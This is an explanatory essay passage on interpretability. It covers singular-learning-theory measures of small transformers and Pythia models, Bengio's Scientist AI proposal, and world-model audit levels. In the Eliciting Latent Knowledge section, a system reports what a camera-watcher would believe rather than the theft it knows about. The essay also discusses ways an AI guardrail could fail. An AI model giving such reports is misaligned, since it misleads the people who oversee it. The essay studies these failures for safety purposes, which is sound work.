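Previous-token heads and induction heads work together to continue repeated sequences. For example, the tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". When the name first appears, a previous-token head records at "urs" that the token before it was "D". When "D" appears again, an induction head finds that record and predicts "urs". The researchers tested both kinds of head on thousands of random token sequences, so that the heads couldn't rely on familiar phrases.

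The first four stages appeared in all five training runs, each of which had a different random start. In three runs, the last stage split further. The coefficient showed boundaries between stages that were not obvious in the loss. Unlike Nanda and colleagues' tests for modular addition, which depended on knowing the algorithm, finding these boundaries did not require knowing in advance what the model would learn.

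However, the plateaus match stages of learning only approximately. Their boundaries depend on the spacing of the snapshots, the amount of smoothing and the slope that counts as flat. Some changes also cross these boundaries. The heads that later form the induction circuit begin to work together during the second stage, and the previous-token heads keep developing during the fourth. In a one-layer model, learning of token pairs again peaked at step 900, but this time at the second plateau, and Hoogland and colleagues did not investigate the fall in the estimate between steps 400 and 900. A plateau can suggest when to look for a change, but the curve doesn't show what changed. They call their evidence preliminary and do not claim a causal link.

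### How a component responds to different data

In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed a more detailed measurement for individual components, such as attention heads. They hold all other weights fixed, sample one head's weights, and record how much the loss rises. They then ask how the average rise would change if the training data contained slightly more of something, such as computer code. This rate of change, divided by nβ, is the head's susceptibility to code.

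Nobody has to retrain the model to calculate it. Mixing in a small share h of code multiplies the density of each sampled setting by exp(−nβh × D), where D is its loss on code minus its loss on the original data. For small h, this reweighting changes the average rise in loss by −nβh times its covariance with D. Dividing by nβh gives

susceptibility = −covariance(rise in loss, D).

The covariance is positive when the two quantities tend to be high in the same samples. The same formula works for a single token in its context, with the loss on that token in place of the loss on code.

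Suppose four sampled settings of a head raise the overall loss by 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. For token A, the values of D are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so changes to the head that harm the model overall harm its prediction of A even more. The covariance is 0.00125 and the susceptibility is −0.00125. Baker and colleagues interpret a negative value as the head helping to predict A, which they call expression. If the values for token B run the other way, from 0.4 down to 0.1, the susceptibility is +0.00125, and they say that the head suppresses B. (They first subtract each head's average over all tokens, which is zero in this example.)

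### Finding the induction circuit again

Baker and colleagues applied this method to the same kind of two-layer transformer. They took 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, including code, patents, legal opinions and emails, and estimated every head's susceptibility to each token. They then used principal component analysis separately in each layer to find the combinations of heads that account for most of the variation in susceptibility.

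The first component accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. It had similar values for every head and mostly separated the beginnings of words from their ends. The second component accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but its values were positive for all five heads that an earlier study of this model had identified in the induction circuit and negative for the other eleven. The tokens at one extreme of this component were mostly in repeated sequences, as one would expect from the circuit's function.

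There are 127 ways to divide eight heads into two groups. If all were equally likely, one component would match the known division in both layers about once in 16,000 cases. The researchers found the same result in all four training runs they examined, so it is unlikely to be a coincidence.

The third component was harder to interpret. Five heads had positive values. The earlier study had linked three of them to closing brackets by switching heads off and measuring how much worse the model performed. A fourth seems to specialise partly in phrases made of a verb and a particle.

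The method grouped the heads without using predefined groups. But the names "induction" and "brackets" came from the earlier study and from six token patterns that the researchers had defined. A reader with only the matrix of susceptibilities could see that five heads respond alike and which tokens they respond to most strongly. They would still need to experiment on the heads to learn how they produce those responses.

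### Single training examples and larger models

A related measurement traces a prediction back to training examples. Influence functions estimate how a model would change if one example counted slightly more. The classical version requires inverting the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which is impossible if some changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids this by sampling the local posterior and calculating

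−covariance(loss on the test example, loss on the training example).

If the settings that do badly on a training sentence also do badly on a test sentence, giving the training sentence more weight should reduce the test loss. Baker and colleagues point out that this influence is a special kind of susceptibility that concerns one prediction instead of one component. *Bayesian Influence Functions* reports that the method matches the best classical ones and its estimator can handle models with billions of weights. The method helps a reader connect a prediction with training data, but doesn't identify the parts of the network that link them.

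*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) collects 780,000 sets of susceptibilities, each for one token in context, from Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights. The sets form clusters for patterns such as the starts of sentences, mathematical notation and code. The paper reports hundreds of such patterns, with the structure persisting in models of other sizes. These clusters are easier to interpret than columns of weights because a person can read the tokens in them. A cluster of sentence starts shows that the model responds to them in a distinctive way, but not how it recognises them.

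Other researchers use susceptibilities to choose training data. *Patterning* (2026) selects tokens that involve the induction circuit and changes their weight in training to influence how the circuit forms. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies the idea to reward models, which score a language model's answers and can develop biases, such as giving higher scores to longer answers. Retraining on changed data is a stronger test than observing a correlation because it checks whether the proposed structure changes as predicted.

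The largest model studied so far with susceptibilities is a reward model with 9 billion weights, and the largest studied with coefficients is Pythia-6.9B. Cost increases with the number of components, since each needs its own samples. Baker and colleagues spent about $5,000 to cover all 384 attention heads in one snapshot of a 1.4-billion-weight model. They don't expect principal component analysis alone to find the more complicated structures in larger models.

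### A test on a known circuit

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tested whether such measurements identify the parts of a larger model that matter for a task. The model was Pythia-1B, and the task was to close nested brackets correctly. The researchers identified 26 of the model's 144 components as a circuit for the task, using only interventions on the model. Part of this circuit represents which brackets are still open. Removing that information lowered accuracy on closing brackets from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random information of the same size left it between 58.4% and 62.6%.

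They then ranked all 144 components twice, by estimated learning coefficient and by how much switching each one off changed the model's predictions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean identical order. The correlation was only 0.16 on natural text containing brackets, for which the researchers had not identified a circuit.

Ji and colleagues also followed the model through 154 training snapshots, using a simpler measure of how steeply the loss rises around each component's weights. Changes in this measure had a typical correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of switching off the same component. But the correlation was still 0.50 when they replaced that component's effect with the median effect across the model. The measure therefore mostly tracked a change throughout the model and revealed much less about which component had changed.

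Steepness measures can also miss the joint effect of components that can replace each other. The eight heads in the first layer had related functions, so switching them all off had a far larger effect than the sum of the effects of switching off each one alone. The sum of the eight steepness measures tracked the individual effects well, with a correlation of 0.71 between changes, but not the joint effect, with a correlation of 0.03. To detect such joint effects, a researcher has to vary the components together.

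### Sensitivity to the sampler settings

The calculation that gave 1/2 for each direction ignored the penalty. With it, a direction of steepness a contributes

(1/2) × nβa / (nβa + γ).

Baker and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 300. At those values, a direction with a = 1,000 contributes 0.495, one with a = 10 contributes 0.25, and one with a = 1 contributes 0.045. The estimate therefore depends on steepness as well as on the number of constrained directions, and γ affects the balance between the two. A reader can't interpret an estimate of 50 without knowing the settings. Comparisons between snapshots are safer if the settings stay the same.

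The sampler can also fail. Hoogland and colleagues show that the estimate can diverge if the slope term is too large, and may not settle if the step size is too small. If the penalty is too weak, the sampler can move to weights with a lower loss. In the earlier worked case, an average loss of 2.98 instead of 3.05 would give an estimate of −20, although the true coefficient can't be negative. Hoogland and colleagues chose their settings by trying many combinations and inspecting how the estimates developed. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) adds that the estimator is probably biased by an amount that depends on the step size, even with very long runs.

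Ji and colleagues raise a more basic concern about whether the samples stay close to the trained model. In Pythia-1B, the standard sampling settings moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When a penalty was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected little except the penalty. The researchers instead restricted the samples to a region where they had checked that predictions barely changed. Their result means that a "local" sample may describe networks that behave quite differently from the trained one. It doesn't show that every earlier estimate is wrong, since the earlier studies used different models and settings. Baker and colleagues likewise call sampling quality the main limitation of their method.

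### Does training resemble Bayesian updating?

Hoogland and colleagues searched for stages in training by analogy with Bayesian learning. As data accumulates, a Bayesian posterior can move suddenly from a simple solution to a more accurate one with a higher learning coefficient. Ordinary training instead follows a single setting of the weights, which at most snapshots is not at a minimum of the loss. The theory defines the coefficient only at a minimum, and the researchers consider it an open question why the estimates look sensible elsewhere.

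*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that gradient descent formally samples a tempered posterior if its steps and batches are small and its noise is equally strong in every direction. Real training may not meet these conditions. For example, the small transformer was trained with AdamW, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) notes that training without noise can get stuck in a local minimum, and its final state may then differ from the Bayesian posterior.

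The small transformer's coefficient also fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, which the analogy doesn't explain. The usual Bayesian examples involve a rise. A Bayesian learner prefers the simpler of two equally accurate solutions, but it should have preferred that solution from the start instead of moving to it later.

These doubts matter most to someone who wants to predict what a model will learn next, or to treat the samples as a record of what it believes. They matter less to someone studying a finished network, because how the loss changes around its weights doesn't depend on how training reached them.

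## Bengio's Scientist AI: hypotheses stated in natural language

Researchers who study trained networks have to work out what the weights mean after training. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to train a system that states its hypotheses in ordinary sentences from the start. He calls it Scientist AI because it is meant to explain data as a scientist would, without pursuing goals of its own. Its posterior log would be a list of sentences with probabilities, such as "The water in this well is safe to drink: 0.81". Anyone could read that list, but it is much harder to establish that the system uses the sentences the way people do.

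### From programs to sentences

Bengio set out the idea in 2024 in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. A hypothesis is a theory that explains the data, and it may be written as a computer program. As in Solomonoff induction, a hypothesis with a description of L bits has a prior proportional to 2^−L. Bengio would train a neural network to estimate the posterior, an approach called amortized inference. He expects the estimates to get closer to the exact posterior as the network grows and trains for longer, even without more data.

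The system would reject any action that a plausible theory predicts will cause serious harm. Suppose three theories about a drug have posterior probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and only the third predicts fatal reactions. With a threshold of 0.01, the system would reject the drug. But if the network wrongly gave the third theory a probability near zero, the system would approve it. Bengio considers this the most serious kind of error, because sampling theories from the network won't reveal one that it leaves out. Giving a false theory too much probability mostly makes the system too cautious.

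Readable theories would help people look for such omissions. Bengio suggested training the network to prefer theories that it can translate into natural language and back with little error. People could then check that it had considered every theory in the scientific literature, so it would miss only theories that humans had missed too. He also expected existing theories to have higher prior probabilities than new ones, since the system could cite an encyclopedia entry instead of spelling the theory out. A reference to one of 16 million entries takes about 24 bits, while a new theory might take thousands. This advantage comes from the choice of description language, as it does for a universal machine with built-in readable parts, and enough data can outweigh it.

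By 2025 the plan included using the system as a guardrail for other AI systems. Safety rules are often ambiguous, so the guardrail would block an action that was too likely to break them under at least one plausible interpretation.

In the current design, described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), each variable in the model is itself a statement in natural language, mathematics or code that is either true or false. The sentences no longer have to be translated from something else. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, contrasts such variables with those in ordinary probabilistic models, which get their meaning from examples of their values. The text of each statement is supposed to supply its meaning, so a user could ask about things that nobody has observed directly.

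### "Someone said X" and "X is true"

The first step is to rewrite the training data. Most documents become communication acts, which record who said what, where and when. The aim is for every record to be true, even if it reports a false claim. "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" is true if he said it. The Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards becomes a true record of what the society stated in 2025. A much smaller set of records uses factual syntax, which the designers reserve for direct measurements, computation results and proven statements.

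The second step is to explain the records. A component called the Explainer proposes latent statements, whose truth the data don't directly reveal. Whenever someone claims X, the Explainer must propose "X is true". The main network, the Predictor, estimates the probability of each proposed statement, and training adjusts it so that these statements help predict the records. The Predictor therefore has to estimate whether claims are true even in subjects such as history, where the data contain few verified facts.

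In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that the system wouldn't conclude that the Earth is flat just because many people said so. The hypothesis that these people share a false belief would explain their statements better, and it would also fit the rest of the data about the planet.

Bengio and colleagues describe the causal models that connect the statements as programs. Given any statement, a program returns a rule for how the statement's truth depends on its causes and on chance. Under one such rule, a seller who has seen a good test result might usually call the water safe. The prior covers all such programs.

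However, the Predictor only estimates the probability that the posterior over these programs implies for each statement. It doesn't store a list of the programs with their probabilities, so a reader sees how probable a statement is but not the full set of causal programs which that probability summarizes.

A user asks about a statement in factual syntax. The Predictor can estimate its probability directly, or the Explainer can generate several sets of intermediate statements for the Predictor to evaluate and average over. The system can also show the user these intermediate statements, as a mathematician would sketch a proof. If the user instead asks what a person would say, the answer is a prediction of human speech, like the output of an ordinary language model.

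### A log for one claim

Suppose someone selling a house says that the water from its well is safe to drink. The Explainer proposes two rival explanations: the seller is reporting a test result, or the seller is guessing. The Predictor gives them probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. It also estimates that the water is safe with probability 0.95 if there was a test and 0.60 if the seller is guessing. The probability that the water is safe is then

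0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.81.

Each row below adds one record to the context of the question.

| Record added | "The seller is reporting a test" | "The seller is guessing" | "The water is safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller said the water is safe | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| The agent's advertisement repeated the claim | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| The local laboratory has no record of a test | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
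| A meter measured nitrate above the legal limit | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The advertisement doesn't change the probabilities, because the agent would have copied the claim under either explanation. The missing laboratory record is 18 times as likely if the seller is guessing (a probability of 0.90 versus 0.05), so it nearly rules out the first explanation. But the probability that the water is safe falls only to 0.63, because the guess could still be right. The meter reading is direct evidence about the water, with a probability of 0.01 if the water is safe and 0.90 if it isn't. It lowers the probability of safety to about 2%.

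The reader here can see which claim lost support, which record lowered it, and why the seller's honesty and the water's safety are separate questions. Someone reading the log of the coin's numbered machines can't see this kind of detail.

Duplicate statements also cause less trouble than duplicate programs. "The water is safe" and "People can safely drink the water" are separate variables that can both be true, so each should get the full probability of 0.81 rather than a share of it. If the Predictor gave one 0.81 and the other 0.40, the reader would know there was an error. Such errors can occur because a real Predictor will never represent a perfectly consistent probability distribution, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge.

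### Where the opacity returns

The table doesn't show how the Predictor computed 0.95 or 0.60. The Predictor is a large neural network, and its weights are as hard to read as any other's. A reader who asks for an explanation gets more sentences, but their probabilities come from the same network. The Explainer is also a trained network, and a reader can't tell from its proposals whether they leave out a third explanation, such as a test of the wrong well.

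The more basic problem is that a sentence may not mean the same thing in the network as it does to a reader. Wentworth argued that a node labelled "tree" needn't represent trees, and the same applies to a node labelled with a whole sentence. The network might use "The water is safe" to mean something slightly different, such as "A careful inspector would conclude that the water is safe". The two agree whenever inspectors are right, but differ when the water contains a poison that inspectors don't test for, which is when a user would most want the truth.

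Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault with a camera. A thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show that it is still there. The system's internal model may include the theft, but when someone asks whether the diamond is safe, the system could either report what its model contains or predict what a person watching the camera would believe. If people supplied the training answers and judged every case correctly, both ways of answering would fit the training data equally well.

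### Bengio's reply and the critics' answer

Bengio and colleagues reply that many kinds of evidence constrain what a sentence can mean in their system. A network's interpretation of "The water is safe" must account for the sentence's paraphrases and translations, the statements it contradicts, relevant measurements and the claims of many different people. A network that gave the sentence a hidden meaning would need a longer description and would usually explain some of this evidence badly.

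This argument works well against arbitrary meanings but less well against the inspector's, because a careful inspector's conclusions are also consistent across paraphrases and translations. The Predictor already needs a detailed model of human judgement to predict what people say, so reusing that model to answer factual questions might add very little to its description. Direct measurements help because they sometimes contradict people's conclusions. They help least with statements about intentions and beliefs, which nobody can observe directly.

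Bengio's second reply is that the system can be useful for safety even if it answers "unknown" to some questions it could have worked out. Its confident answers should be reliable, and a cautious user can refuse to act on the rest. Future harm is uncertain, so the user would ask whether the posterior probability of harm is below, say, 1%. That question has a definite answer, even if nobody can calculate it yet.

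Bengio and colleagues define what counts as a failure of this kind of caution. With their tolerance set at 0.1, for example, the Predictor fails if it gives a statement a probability above 95% when the exact posterior gives it less than 90%, or makes the corresponding error near zero. They prove that such failures become vanishingly rare as training continues, assuming that the Predictor's estimates converge to the posterior on the questions people ask. They separately assume that the network understands the statements as intended, and the latent-knowledge objection disputes this second assumption. Even if both assumptions hold, the exact posterior can be wrong when the data are poor, and a partly trained Predictor may be overconfident on rare questions.

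Their third reply is that serious harm would require many errors that all point the same way. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users to allow such harm. If the errors were independent and each had a probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They stress that this figure is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence.

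Independence matters here because a single misunderstanding could cause all the errors. Suppose there were a 1% chance that the network took "harmful" to mean "a reviewer would call it harmful", and that this mistake would cause every error. The probability of all 10,000 errors would then be at least 1%. Bengio and colleagues agree that such a systematic misreading would be dangerous. They argue that it must be rare among networks with a similar training loss and that nothing in training favors it, but they haven't measured how rare it is.

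They also acknowledge that they have only partly solved the latent-knowledge problem, since a network could encode beliefs that it can't express in words. When someone at his 2025 talk asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio said that the meanings of latent statements could drift. He has arguments that this won't happen but said he couldn't completely rule it out.

He suggested checking whether the system uses statements as a normal language model would. This could catch a system that gives a statement a strange meaning, but a network that predicts what people would conclude would probably pass, because language models learn from what people write. A harder test would use claims that experts accepted even though measurements in the training data counted against them. A system that had only learned to predict expert opinion should then answer differently from one that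 had weighed the evidence.

### How much of a world model can people audit?

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio, proposed a related approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want AI systems to come with a proof, or at least a quantitative guarantee, that they satisfy a safety specification. Any such guarantee depends on a world model, a description of how the system's actions affect the world. They grade world models roughly as follows:

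| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | No explicit model; the assumptions are implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box |
| 2 | A trained generator of causal models, which people can test by checking that it gives enough probability to human theories |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of physical laws |
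| 5 | No particular model, because the guarantee covers all possible worlds |

Bengio's 2024 proposal fits level 2 well, since he wanted to check that the network had considered every human theory. The current design makes individual statements easier to read but doesn't reach level 3. Even if experts read a thousand explanations and found no mistakes, they would have audited only those answers, not the model that produced them. A full audit would have to cover the causal programs, which exist only in the theory.

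Level 3 may be practical in a narrow field, such as controlling a single chemical plant, where engineers already write models that other engineers review. Experts checking a model of the whole world would face the problem of scale that Byrnes raised about large symbolic models. Readable sentences would help, but there would be far too many for anyone to check.

### What exists so far

Scientist AI was still a proposal in late 2026. The theory paper contains no experiments, so it gives no figures for the Predictor's accuracy, calibration or honesty. It lists what the system for rewriting training data must do but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. It also leaves the design of agents built on the Predictor to later work.

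Some parts of the proposal are older. Bengio said in 2024 that his group had trained networks on a small scale to generate causal graphs, which are diagrams showing which variables affect which others. Those experiments didn't test whether a network uses sentences as people do.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he planned to build a rough early version that probably wouldn't meet all the conditions of the mathematical guarantees. LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025 to develop the system, has since received much more money. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reported in September 2026 that the C$300 million would pay for researchers and computing infrastructure. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as in development.

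Bengio and colleagues suggest testing a working version by asking about the same claim in both syntaxes, rephrasing or translating it, and checking that the system doesn't accept contradictory statements. Researchers could also fine-tune an existing language model on the rewritten data, which would be a quicker way to look for improvements in honesty. The full design calls for training the Predictor from scratch, so success with a fine-tuned model would be encouraging but wouldn't show that the guarantees hold.
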